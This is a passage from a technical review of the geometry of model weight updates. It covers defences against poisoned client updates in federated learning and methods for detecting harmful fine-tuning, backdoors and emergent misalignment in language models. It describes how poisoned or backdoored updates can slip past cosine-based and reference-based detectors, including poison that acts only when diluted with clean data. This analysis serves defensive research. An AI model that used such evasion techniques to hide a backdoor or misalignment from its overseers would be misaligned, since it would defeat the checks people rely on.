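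How much honest updates differ in direction depends on the data and on how long each client trains. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) compared honest updates in image recognition and found that they pointed in almost the same direction when clients had similar data and took many training steps. They were less similar when the data differed. When each client took only one step, the cosines between updates varied widely even with similar data, and many were negative.

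Because of this spread, a defence can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, the study's plain average reached 80.2% accuracy with similar client data and 63.4% with dissimilar data. Krum, which adopts the single update closest to its neighbours, fell from 72.0% to 27.1%. When clients' data differ, a single client's update leaves out what the model could learn from the others.

In *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) also describe updates from different clients as almost orthogonal, but give no figures. They did measure how each client's model changed over time, in a system that learned to recognise modes of transport from the phone data of ten people in Montréal. The cosine between an honest client's successive models was between 0.95 and 1, while an attacker's varied widely between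 0 and 1.

These two findings aren't directly comparable. The cosines over time compare the output-layer weights of whole models, which can be nearly parallel even when the updates are perpendicular. An honest client's updates could therefore have changed direction even though the high cosines show that its model changed gradually.

### Noise and conflict late in training

Honest updates can also become less similar as training proceeds. Near the end, the clients have little left to improve together, so the part their updates share shrinks, while the random part due to each client's examples remains. The cosine between two updates is 0.5 when the shared part is as long as the random part of each, and about 0.01 when it is a tenth as long.

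Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, call the resulting loss of protection "late-stage failure". They model honest updates near convergence as random noise around zero, which an attacker's updates can resemble in both length and direction. In their plots, the malicious clients' updates were separate from the honest ones in round 5 but mixed in with them by round 45.

Che and colleagues' explanation puts too much weight on updates becoming short. Dividing every update by 1,000 leaves all the angles and all the ratios between distances unchanged. The cosines stop separating honest from poisoned updates only if the part the updates share shrinks faster than the noise. Che and colleagues also calculate that a noisy update is equally likely to have a positive or negative cosine with the average. But their filter includes each client's own update in that average, so with ten equally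 long, unrelated updates, every cosine would be about 0.32. The filter would then accept every client, so it still wouldn't protect against poisoning.

They tested several defences on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which had relabelled dogs as cats. The figures are averages over rounds 21 to 50:

| Defence | Attack success | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.1% | 60.5% |
| Median of each weight | 34.8% | 60.5% |
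| Trimmed mean | 37.8% | 62.4% |
| Multi-Krum (averages several updates chosen by Krum) | 42.0% | 61.1% |
| FLTrust | 50.8% | 62.4% |

FLTrust had one of the best overall accuracies and the highest attack success. The defences were weak late in training, but these results don't show that noise was the reason. Relabelling one class is a narrow change that a test on the whole update vector might miss at any stage. A plot of the cosines for honest and poisoned updates over the whole run would be better evidence about the role of noise.

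The 2023 experimental study provides more direct evidence that noise among honest updates helps attackers. Clients that took one step per round computed it from 64 to 2,500 examples. Using more examples reduces random variation, and most of the defences, including plain averaging, resisted one attack better as the number grew. Even with 2,500 examples, all of a client's data, only one defence reached an acceptable accuracy.

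Honest updates don't always become short. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) trained a digit classifier with two clients for 1,000 rounds. The clients' updates shrank together with their average when their data were compatible. When the data conflicted, the average still went to zero, but the individual updates stayed long and even grew. Two updates that average to zero must point in opposite directions, so if the server used one of these honest clients as its reference, the other client's update would have a cosine similarity of −1 with it.

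### Poisoned updates that are too similar

Some poisoned updates stand out because their direction is unusually close to the model's. Yaldiz, Zhang and Avestimehr (2023), in *Secure Federated Learning Against Model Poisoning Attacks via Client Filtering*, measured the cosine similarity between the last layer of each update and that of the current global model. They simulated 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round, and began an attack with 30% malicious clients in round 200. The average cosine similarity rose sharply, well above its level in a run with only honest clients.

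This cosine compares an update with the model's weights, whereas the direction tests described so far compare updates with each other, so it doesn't show whether two clients' updates point in similar directions. If the weights are (1, 0), the updates (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1) both have a cosine of about 0.1 with them, but their cosine with each other is −0.98. Even with the higher cosines, then, malicious updates could point away from the honest ones.

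Yaldiz and colleagues turned the finding into a defence called CosDefense. The server takes the absolute value of each client's cosine with the global weights, rescales the values to run from 0 to 1, and excludes every client that isn't below the mean. Under attack, the final accuracies were:

| Images | Plain averaging | Krum | Clipping and median | CosDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.8% | 9.8% | 19.3% | 83.4% |
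| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10% | 21.2% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10% | 20.9% | 52.0% |

The improvement is large, but Yaldiz and colleagues tested only one type of attack. The highest score is never below the mean, so the server excludes at least one client per round even if every client is honest. For example, if five honest clients have absolute cosines of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, it excludes three of them. Because the score is an absolute value, an honest client with strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward the origin, can score as high as an attacker.

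A poisoned update can also lie close to the honest ones in Euclidean distance, as in one attack tested in the 2023 experimental study. When clients had similar CIFAR-10 data and a quarter of them were malicious, plain averaging, which has no defence, reached 76.2% accuracy under this attack. Krum, which chooses the update with the closest neighbours, reached only 54.5%. Attackers who know a server's test can keep their updates within its limits.

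A client that only reorders its hidden units returns a very different weight vector for the same function, so a large difference in weights doesn't prove poisoning.

### Probing each client separately

A server with its own reference update still has to decide whether a client whose update is far from it is malicious or just unusual. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning* that any fixed reference will lead the server to reject honest outliers. FLTrust, for example, computes its reference from a small root dataset that can't represent every client, and gives no weight to a client whose update points more than 90 degrees away from the server's.

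Their defence, RECESS, tests how each client responds to a small change:

1. The server takes the client's previous gradient, shortens it and turns it slightly, by at most 18 degrees in the main experiments.
2. It sends this vector to the client as if it were the group's combined gradient.
3. The client trains from there and returns a new gradient $g$.
4. The server computes the cosine $S$ between the vector it sent and $g$, and uses $S$ and the length of $g$ to score the response.

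The score, called the abnormality, is

$$\text{abnormality}=\begin{cases}-S\,\lVert g\rVert & \text{if }S<0\\[2pt]-S/\lVert g\rVert & \text{if }S\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

A client's abnormality is positive if the client has reversed direction, and it is highest when the reversed gradient is long. Each client starts with a trust score of 1, and the server subtracts a tenth of the abnormality after each test. Only a long period of good behaviour can raise the trust score. Clients with more trust have more weight in the average, and a client whose trust reaches zero is excluded.

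The idea is that an honest client keeps moving the model toward its own data, however unusual they are, while an attacker who calculates each update from other clients' updates changes direction more erratically. Yan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, where clients had similar data, and on FEMNIST, where each client had characters handwritten by a different person. In the attacks shown here, the attacker could see the honest clients' gradients.

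| Images and condition | Plain averaging | FLTrust | RECESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 66.1% | 63.4% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of five attacks | – | 46.4% | 60.4% |
| FEMNIST, no attack | 82.4% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| FEMNIST, worst of five attacks | – | 71.5% | 79.6% |

RECESS clearly did better under attack, but the results without an attack don't fit the criticism of FLTrust very well. FLTrust lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the clients were alike, but not on FEMNIST, where they differed and a fixed reference should have rejected more useful updates. Overall accuracy may not show harm to a few writers, so accuracy for each client would be a better test.

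RECESS also lost little accuracy when Yan and colleagues made the CIFAR-10 clients' data less alike. Under one attack, its accuracy fell from 62.9% with similar data to 58.4% with very uneven data. The accuracy of FLDetector, which predicts a client's next update from its history, fell from 51.8% to 1.8%.

However, a client that trains normally on false data can respond to the test as consistently as an honest one. In a backdoor experiment on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on all triggered images when RECESS was the only defense, compared with at most 2.5% with FLTrust. Combining RECESS with a median stopped the backdoor but, when there was no attack, lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.5% to 63.8%.

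The tests also use rounds that could have gone to training. Yan and colleagues found that about ten rounds of tests were usually enough. But when an attacker knew about the tests and tried to avoid them, ten rounds left FEMNIST accuracy at 34.6%, and raising it to 80.1% took 200.

### Comparing a client with its own past

A cheaper option is to use each client's history without sending it anything special. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, compare a client's latest update with its previous one. Every client starts with a trust score of 1. If the cosine between the two updates is negative, the score falls to zero and the server removes the client permanently. Otherwise the server subtracts

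$$0.1\times\bigl[(1-\cos\varphi)+\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert\bigr],$$

where $u_{t-1}$ and $u_t$ are the two updates and $\varphi$ is the angle between them. The server then looks for gaps in the distribution of trust scores and averages only the updates from the highest group.

In tests with four attacks, honest clients' cosines stayed near 1, while malicious clients' cosines fluctuated or became negative. These are actual cosines between updates, which makes them better evidence of consistency than the comparison of whole models by Al Mallah and colleagues. When there was no attack, KeTS's accuracy was close to that of plain averaging. It was 62.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.3% for plain averaging, and the difference was at most 0.14 percentage points on the other three datasets.

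KeTS's rule would be risky if honest updates became mostly noise. Successive updates would then be nearly perpendicular, and about half of their cosines would be slightly negative, so KeTS would permanently remove about half the honest clients in a single round. This did not happen in Gangwal and colleagues' main experiments, which lasted 30 to 50 rounds, but it might in a longer run.

An attacker that is consistent from the start is a more immediate problem. When malicious clients reversed their honest updates in every round, basic KeTS reached only 30.0% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, while Krum reached 69.3%. Basic KeTS compares each client's updates with that client's earlier ones, and this comparison did not expose the attackers because their reversed updates were consistent from round to round. An extended version that also compares updates with a running average of past global updates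 reached 73.2%, but it relies on a shared reference again and works only if attackers are in the minority.

Al Mallah and colleagues' defence, attestedFL, combines three checks on a client's history. The server measures whether the client's model is approaching the global model, whether its output layer changes steadily, and whether its errors on a small validation set are falling. In one targeted attack on MNIST, the first check alone raised accuracy by only 1%, because the attackers were training toward a steady goal, but the other two checks helped more. With 50 clients and unoptimised code, the full defence made each MNIST round take 2.8 times as long.

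### What a cosine of 0.1 leaves unmeasured

Even a perfect reference gives the server only one number about an update's direction. Let $r$ be the reference direction and $u$ an update of length 1 with a cosine of 0.1. We can split $u$ into a part along $r$ and a part $p$ perpendicular to it:

$$u=0.1\,r+p,\qquad \lVert p\rVert=\sqrt{1-0.1^2}\approx0.995.$$

If an update has a cosine of 0.1 with the reference, the part of it perpendicular to the reference is 99.5% as long as the whole update. In a model with a million weights, that part can point anywhere in 999,999 dimensions without changing the cosine. Two updates can therefore both have a cosine of 0.1 with the reference and a cosine of −0.98 with each other.

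Averaging updates cancels some of their movement perpendicular to the reference direction, but only where the perpendicular parts are unrelated. Suppose 100 updates of length 1 all have a cosine of 0.1 with the reference. Their average moves the model by 0.1 in the reference direction. If the perpendicular parts are random, they mostly cancel and leave a perpendicular movement of about 0.1. If 20 clients share the same perpendicular part, those clients alone move the model by about 0.2 in that direction, twice as far as it moves along the reference. These clients could be attackers, or they could be honest hospitals that treat the same rare disease.

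A hidden behaviour may need a much smaller change. Adding a perpendicular change one tenth as long as an update lowers the update's cosine with the reference from 0.1 to 0.0995. Honest clients' cosines can easily differ by more than that. Che and colleagues therefore argue that a cosine computed over the whole model can miss a backdoor confined to a small fraction of the weights.

One response is to look only at the weights where poisoning should be most visible. False labels have a direct effect on a classifier's last layer. For one example, the gradient for the weights of class $i$ is

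$$\nabla w_i=(p_i-y_i)\,a,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that class, $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and $a$ is the input to the last layer. Suppose the model sees a dog and gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 and "cat" a probability of 0.1. With the correct label, the gradients for the two classes are −0.2$a$ and 0.1$a$. If a client labels the image "cat", they become 0.8$a$ and −0.9$a$, so both reverse direction.

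Honest clients with different mixes of labels also differ most in the last layer. Yaldiz and colleagues trained ten separate models on unevenly divided MNIST data and found that this layer had the lowest cosine similarity between clients. The server can detect a change of labels more easily there, but it still has to distinguish an unusual mix of labels from false labels.

*FL-OA* (2026) instead selects weights by their importance. On CIFAR-100 with very uneven client data, the cosine between honest and malicious updates was more informative when computed on these critical weights than on all weights. Restricting the test this way reduces the unmeasured part, but the test still doesn't detect changes to the other weights.

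### Adding evidence beyond the weights

Secure-CHG, the defence Che and colleagues propose for late training, multiplies each client's last-layer gradient by the client's loss on its own data and compares the resulting vectors. A client with contradictory labels tends to keep a high loss after the honest clients' losses have fallen, so its vector stays long.

In the test with dogs and cats, Secure-CHG lowered attack success from 47.1% to 18.8%, with the same overall accuracy as plain averaging. Both of its stages were necessary. The geometric filters alone left attack success at 33.1%, while the loss-based step alone raised it to 67.3%, because the attackers had received high scores early in training. On images of steel defects, Secure-CHG lowered attack success from 40.8% to 24.9%, but on medical images only from 9.5% to 8.9%. The median gave higher overall accuracy than Secure-CHG on the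 steel images, 56.0% compared with 52.4%.

The early filters exclude the lowest-scoring quarter of clients, whether or not any are malicious. Later in training, an honest client with difficult or rare data may also have a high loss, and Che and colleagues leave distinguishing it from an attacker to future work. Their method also assumes that clients report their losses truthfully, since the server can't calculate the losses without their data.

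Other recent defences examine how an update changes a network's internal signals or how compression affects the update. *PenTiDef* (2026) compares hidden-layer outputs using CKA, a similarity score for two networks' internal representations. In a test with 40% malicious participants, honest models mostly scored above 0.8. CRAFT, the method in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, has the server compress each update again and measure the effect. This adds to the server's work. The mathematical argument for CRAFT covers only clients with similar or mildly different data. When their data differ more, honest clients spread out in these measurements too.

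The survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) recommends testing defences at several levels of difference between clients' data and reporting attack success, accuracy without an attack, and the gap in results between clients. A filter that rejects updates from a small group of clients with unusual data may barely change the average accuracy, even if the model becomes much worse for that group.

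## Harmful and harmless fine-tuning of language models

Clients in federated learning usually follow one training procedure, so their updates differ mainly because of their data. People who fine-tune published language models choose their own methods and settings as well as their data, and often release only the resulting weights. Anyone with the original model can subtract its weights from the released ones to get the update. But we can only use the update's angle and length to detect harmful training if we know how much harmless updates differ from one another.

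### How far harmless updates agree

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with several methods on the same set of worked maths solutions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the model to reproduce all the solutions. RFT uses only the correct ones, and RIFT weights each solution by its correctness. DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives that token. Offline GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and DPO, a form of preference training, learns from pairs of better and worse solutions. Nikolich and colleagues also ran online GRPO, in which the model learns from new solutions it generates.

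| Method | Cosine with the SFT update | Length of update |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 2.84 |
| RFT | 0.977 | 2.82 |
| RIFT | 0.967 | 3.04 |
| Offline GRPO | about 0.74 | – |
| DFT | 0.572 | – |
| DPO | about 0.06 | about 0.2 |
| Online GRPO | 0.025 | 0.30 |

DPO and online GRPO, whose updates were furthest from SFT's, did the least damage. The original model solved 94% of a set of school maths problems. Models trained with these two methods solved 93–94%, while those trained with the other five solved 87–88%. However, the DPO run used a learning rate ten times lower than SFT's and far fewer training examples. Changing SFT's learning rate by a factor of ten was enough to produce an update roughly three times as long as the original SFT update, with a cosine of about 0.55 between the two.

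The random seed mattered even more. The updates from two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, although models on the straight line between two such runs performed as well as the two fine-tuned models. The cause is LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with less memory, which all these runs used. LoRA represents the update to a matrix as a product $BA$ of two thin matrices and trains only those. $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, so at first only $B$ changes, and the update contains only the part of the gradient that lies in the $r$-dimensional space spanned by the rows of $A$.

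Let $g$ be one row of the gradient, with $n$ entries, and let $P$ and $P'$ be the projections onto the directions that two seeds happen to choose. On average

$$\langle gP,\,gP'\rangle=\left(\frac rn\right)^2\lVert g\rVert^2,\qquad \lVert gP\rVert^2=\lVert gP'\rVert^2=\frac rn\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

so the cosine is about $r/n$. Nikolich and colleagues used $r=32$, and many of the model's matrices have 2,560 inputs, which gives 0.0125. Two runs that learn from the same data can therefore start out nearly perpendicular. They grow more alike as $A$ also adapts.

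*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.42 between separate LoRA runs on the same base model and task. The average is 0.014 when the tasks differ. A harmless update trained on a different task from a trusted update therefore normally has a cosine near zero with it.

Even two updates trained on the same task can have a cosine close to zero. The evolution strategy described earlier matched GRPO's accuracy, but Hoy and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.0001 between the two updates. The evolution strategy's update was much longer, but it therefore still moved the model less than 1% as far in GRPO's direction as GRPO did.

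### An update that weakens safety without harmful data

Training data can contain nothing harmful and still make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on such data, and a judge scored its answers to harmful requests from 1 (refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The average score was 2.82, compared with 1.13 after ordinary benign training and 4.64 after openly harmful training.

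They then looked for the difference in the weights. In separate runs with 100 examples per condition, they compared updates after 25 training steps, using only the value-projection matrices of the attention layers. The comparison included a matched benign dataset and two openly harmful ones, LLM-LAT and ShadowAlign. They computed each cosine first over all these weights and then over the 5% in each matrix where the misaligning and benign updates differed most. The last column below shows the calculated result of this selection alone.

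| Updates compared | All weights | Selected 5% | Expected from selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligning and benign | 0.62 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Misaligning and LLM-LAT | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Benign and LLM-LAT | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Misaligning and ShadowAlign | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Benign and ShadowAlign | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Choosing weights by their difference lowers the cosine whatever the data. Let $a$ and $b$ be the entries of the two updates at one weight, and suppose that they follow bell curves with variance 1 and correlation $\rho=0.62$. Then $a+b$ and $a-b$ are independent, with average squares of $2(1+\rho)$ and $2(1-\rho)$. Keeping the 5% of weights with the largest differences multiplies the average square of $a-b$ by $k\approx5.6$ and leaves that of $a+b$ unchanged. The cosine over the selected weights is therefore

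$$\frac{(1+\rho)-k(1-\rho)}{(1+\rho)+k(1-\rho)}=\frac{1.62-2.12}{1.62+2.12}\approx-0.13.$$

Real updates don't follow bell curves exactly, but the selection could account for the entire fall from 0.62 to −0.06.

Wang and colleagues take the misaligning update's greater similarity to the harmful updates on the selected weights as a sign that they share a component. But the same calculation, using only the cosines over all weights, predicts those four figures to within 0.02, so the selected weights add little evidence. Over all weights, the misaligning update was closer to the harmful ones by just 0.03 and 0.01, and gaps this small might not hold with a different random seed. The two openly harmful updates had a cosine of only 0.26 with each other, so there was no single harmful direction to compare with.

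### Scoring an update against known examples

A more successful approach places an update between several reference updates instead of measuring its angle to one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, built a method called TRACE that works as follows:

1. Fine-tune copies of the base model on harmful answers, on refusals of harmful requests, and on ordinary useful tasks.
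2. Average the updates from the harmful runs to get $\mu_C$. Average the refusal and useful updates, with equal weight for each type, to get $\mu_N$.
3. Find the numbers $\gamma_C,\gamma_N\ge0$ that bring $\gamma_C\mu_C+\gamma_N\mu_N$ as close as possible to the unknown update.
4. Take $\gamma_C/(\gamma_C+\gamma_N)$ as the harmfulness score.

Doubling the unknown update doubles both coefficients and leaves the score unchanged, so TRACE depends only on the update's direction. Bao and colleagues compared it with a score based only on the update's length. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update scores higher than a harmless one, averaged over four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Guessing would give 0.5.

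| Test | Length alone | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Same data sources as the references | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Same requests, answered or refused | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| A different collection of harmful data | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Entirely new data | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The second test is the most informative because both sets of models were trained on the same harmful requests, one to answer them and the other to refuse. The length of a weight update doesn't reliably indicate harmful fine-tuning, because it grew with further training whether or not the data were harmful.

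Across 760 fine-tuned models, the score also had a rank correlation of at least 0.986 with the share of harmful examples in a mixture, for every base model. Its rank correlation with behaviour, measured by the success of attacks on the model, was lower, ranging from 0.72 to 0.93 in a separate set of 300 models.

References made with LoRA could also rank fully fine-tuned models, and references made with full fine-tuning could rank LoRA models. For three of the four base models, however, the direction from harmless to harmful training under LoRA had a cosine of 0.006 or less with the corresponding direction under full fine-tuning. A cosine of 0.006 is still more than 100 standard deviations above chance for the roughly 670 million Llama weights compared. The score can rank models despite these low cosines because it is a ratio, so both coefficients can be small as long as their relative size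 changes with the data.

TRACE ignores any part of an update that lies outside the plane spanned by its two references. With references (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the updates (0.3, 0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0.6, 10) both score 1/3. This may be why it missed backdoors in models that Bao and colleagues trained to give toxic answers only when a trigger word appeared. The probability of ranking a backdoored model above a clean one was 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected by chance. Adding a reference made from other backdoored models raised this probability to 0.72, which is useful but far from reliable.

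### Backdoors as difference vectors

The reference for backdoors treats an attack as a direction in weight space. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, make this idea more precise by fine-tuning one model with the backdoor and another on the same task without it, and subtracting:

$$v=\theta_{\text{backdoored}}-\theta_{\text{clean}}.$$

Adding all of $v$ to the clean model must reproduce the backdoored one, but one can also change the multiple of $v$ or apply the vector to another model. In tests on image classifiers built from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adding more of the vector sharply raised the attack's success while accuracy on ordinary images stayed about the same. Subtracting a vector made from a simple white-square trigger weakened attacks with other, unknown triggers.

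Pawlak and colleagues also measured cosines between backdoor vectors, finding values of 0.39 to 0.47 for fixed triggers and 0.60 to 0.72 for triggers optimised against the base model. These cosines need their own baseline because difference vectors can share an endpoint. For example, subtracting two clean models from the same backdoored model gives two vectors that share an endpoint. If all three models are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the vectors meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the models differ only by noise between training runs.

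That noise also makes subtraction risky, since $v$ contains everything that differed between the two runs. According to Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, defences that subtract backdoor vectors often can't remove the backdoor without damaging the ordinary task. They also derived a limit on how far such arithmetic can be trusted. Take two fine-tuned models a distance $\lVert\delta\rVert$ apart and mix their weights in proportions $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The internal signals of the mixed model differ from the same mixture of the two models' signals by at most

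$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature along the line between them. Doubling the distance quadruples the bound. The length of a difference vector therefore matters here even if its direction is right, because a long step can leave the region where weights and signals change together. Like Pawlak and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues worked with image models, so neither study shows how well subtraction would remove a backdoor from a language model.

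### Poison that works only when diluted

Adding and subtracting updates relies on the assumption that each part of the training data contributes separately. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where this assumption fails badly. They instructed a copy of the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had produced for other users, the fine-tuned model gave German answers to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

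The extra training steps weren't responsible, since training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of answers in German peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned. Harmful behaviour followed a similar pattern. Training only on examples of cheating on graded tasks, paired with a system prompt that asked for cheating, had little wider effect. Mixing these with clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

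Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a two-weight version shows what it could mean for updates. Let $a$ link the German habit to the number task and $b$ link it to the name. Suppose the task has three times as strong a signal as the name, so poisoned examples require $3a+b=1$ and clean ones require $3a=0$. If training prefers the shortest update that fits the data, the results are:

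| Training data | Update $(a,b)$ | Effect of the name on an unrelated question |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned only | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| Clean only | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Both | (0, 1) | 1 |

The clean data alone produce no update, but adding them to the poisoned data turns the poisoned update by 72 degrees and makes it about three times as long. Clarke and colleagues measured behaviour rather than weights, so these numbers illustrate their explanation and are not measurements. The example shows how someone who trains on a suspicious batch alone and inspects the update could miss the batch's effect in a larger dataset.

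Bao and colleagues' mixtures gave more orderly results, in that the score rose almost linearly with the share of harmful data. But the updates from mixed data still differed substantially from weighted averages of the harmful and harmless updates.

### Broad and narrow misalignment

A model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, even without a trigger. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is puzzling because the model could fit the same examples by changing only its behaviour on code or finance.

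One possible reason is that the broad change lowers the training loss more per unit of length. For a short update of length $s$ in the direction $u$, the loss falls by about $s\langle-\nabla\mathcal L,u\rangle$. If the broad direction has a cosine of 0.2 with the negative gradient and the narrow one has 0.1, the narrow update must be twice as long to reduce the loss as much. A fair test therefore compares the loss of both solutions at equal length, because a longer update can reach a low loss even in a worse direction.

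Most of the available evidence compares loss without holding the length of the update fixed. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier work that found the broad solution more efficient and more stable than the narrow one. In their own experiments, models with a lower loss on the narrow data were usually more misaligned elsewhere. They also trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, hoping to find a run that fitted the data at least as well but behaved better. Some runs appeared to, but their advantages shrank as the team collected more answers, as would be expected if the differences were due to chance.

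Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA, which may have limited what they could find. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) varied LoRA's rank, the number $r$ above, from 1 to 64. As the rank rose, broad misalignment fell almost to zero, while the model wrote insecure code more often. The paper suggests that a low-rank update has too little freedom to learn a narrow skill, so training strengthens a general tendency that the model already has. Changing the rank can also change how far training moves the weights, so the updates being compared may differ in length as well as rank.

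### Constraining the update

If harmful behaviour had its own directions in weight space, a developer could block updates along them. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five language models, starting with the main directions of the update that had made each model safe. They fine-tuned the models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting update that lay along those directions. This reduced harmfulness, but it also reduced maths accuracy, and did so faster than removing random directions. In the aligned models, useful and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the reversed safety update.

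Preventing weights from changing along a direction may not prevent the behaviour associated with it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) prevented the weights that write to a "persona" subspace from changing along that subspace. The rate of broad misalignment was 26.6% with this restriction and 26.7% without it. This might be because a layer's output can still change along a restricted direction if its inputs from earlier layers change.

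Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, had more success with WSR-Tune, a method that chooses its directions from safety examples. It first runs harmful requests and safe refusals through the model and records the inputs to each layer. It collects the main directions of these inputs in an orthogonal matrix $U$ and replaces the weight matrix $W$ with $\widetilde W=WU$. It then freezes the 10% of entries in $\widetilde W$ that most strongly affect the loss on the safety examples, and ordinary fine-tuning changes the rest.

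Multiplying by $U$ is a rotation, so it preserves the length of every update and the angle between any two. After the rotation, freezing an entry fixes a weighted sum of the original weights instead of a single weight. For example, if safety depended on the sum of two weights, protecting it in the original coordinates would require freezing both. After a 45-degree rotation, one coordinate is proportional to their sum and the other to their difference, so freezing the first is enough.

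| Fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No weights frozen | 53.84 |
| 10% of original weights frozen | 33.95 |
| 30% frozen | 21.44 |
| 50% frozen | 18.43 |
| WSR-Tune, 10% of rotated weights frozen | 14.67 |

These scores are averages over four ways of making harmful requests. WSR-Tune protected the model better than freezing five times as many ordinary weights, and Kim and colleagues report a better trade-off between safety and performance on the new task. The developer needs suitable safety examples, an extra round of calculations before training, and a matrix $U$ for each layer, which has nearly 17 million entries when the layer has 4,096 inputs. Training on the new task cannot use the frozen directions, which protect only the behaviour that the safety examples cover.

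A small fraction of the weights in a model's vector can have a large effect on its behaviour. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set to zero weights that supported harmful answers but were not important for ordinary tasks. This removed at most about 0.001% of a model's weights and greatly reduced its ability to answer harmful requests. In a separate experiment, they removed weights linked to emergent misalignment before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then caused less misalignment on other subjects, but the model still learned the narrow behaviour.

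Deleting 0.001% of the weights turns the whole weight vector by only about 0.2 degrees if the deleted weights are of typical size, and by less than 2 degrees even if they are ten times larger. The deletion had side effects, including more refusals of harmless questions about finance. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability.

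## Permutation symmetry: one network at many points

Deleting a tiny fraction of a model's weights can change its behaviour while barely changing the direction of its weight vector. Conversely, renumbering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, can greatly change the vector's direction while leaving the network's function exactly the same, because the units have no natural order. This property, called permutation symmetry, is the main reason why a large angle between two separately trained networks is poor evidence that they behave differently.

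### Swapping two units

Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU hidden units, one output and no biases. The first hidden unit has input weights (1, 0) and output weight 3. The second has input weights (0, 1) and output weight −1. The network computes

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Swapping the units only changes the order of the two terms, so the output stays the same for every input. But the weight vector changes from $\theta$ to $\theta'$:

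$$\theta=(1,0,0,1,3,-1),\qquad \theta'=(0,1,1,0,-1,3).$$

Both vectors have a squared length of 12, so each is about 3.5 long. Their inner product is −6, so the cosine between them is −0.5 and the angle is 120 degrees. The distance between them is 6.

The average of the two vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1), which is a different network:

| Input | Original | Swapped | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
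| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Each averaged unit is half of one original unit and half of the other. The averaged network computes ReLU$(x_1+x_2)$, so the two inputs now have the same effect.

For a layer of any size, we can write the new order as a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The reordered network has

$$W_1'=PW_1,\qquad b_1'=Pb_1,\qquad W_2'=W_2P^{\top}.$$

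The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, so reordering before or after it makes no difference: $\sigma(Pz)=P\sigma(z)$. Since $P^{\top}P$ is the identity matrix,

$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x+Pb_1)+b_2=W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2.$$

In a deeper network, each layer can have its own permutation, and in a convolutional network the units to reorder are whole filters.

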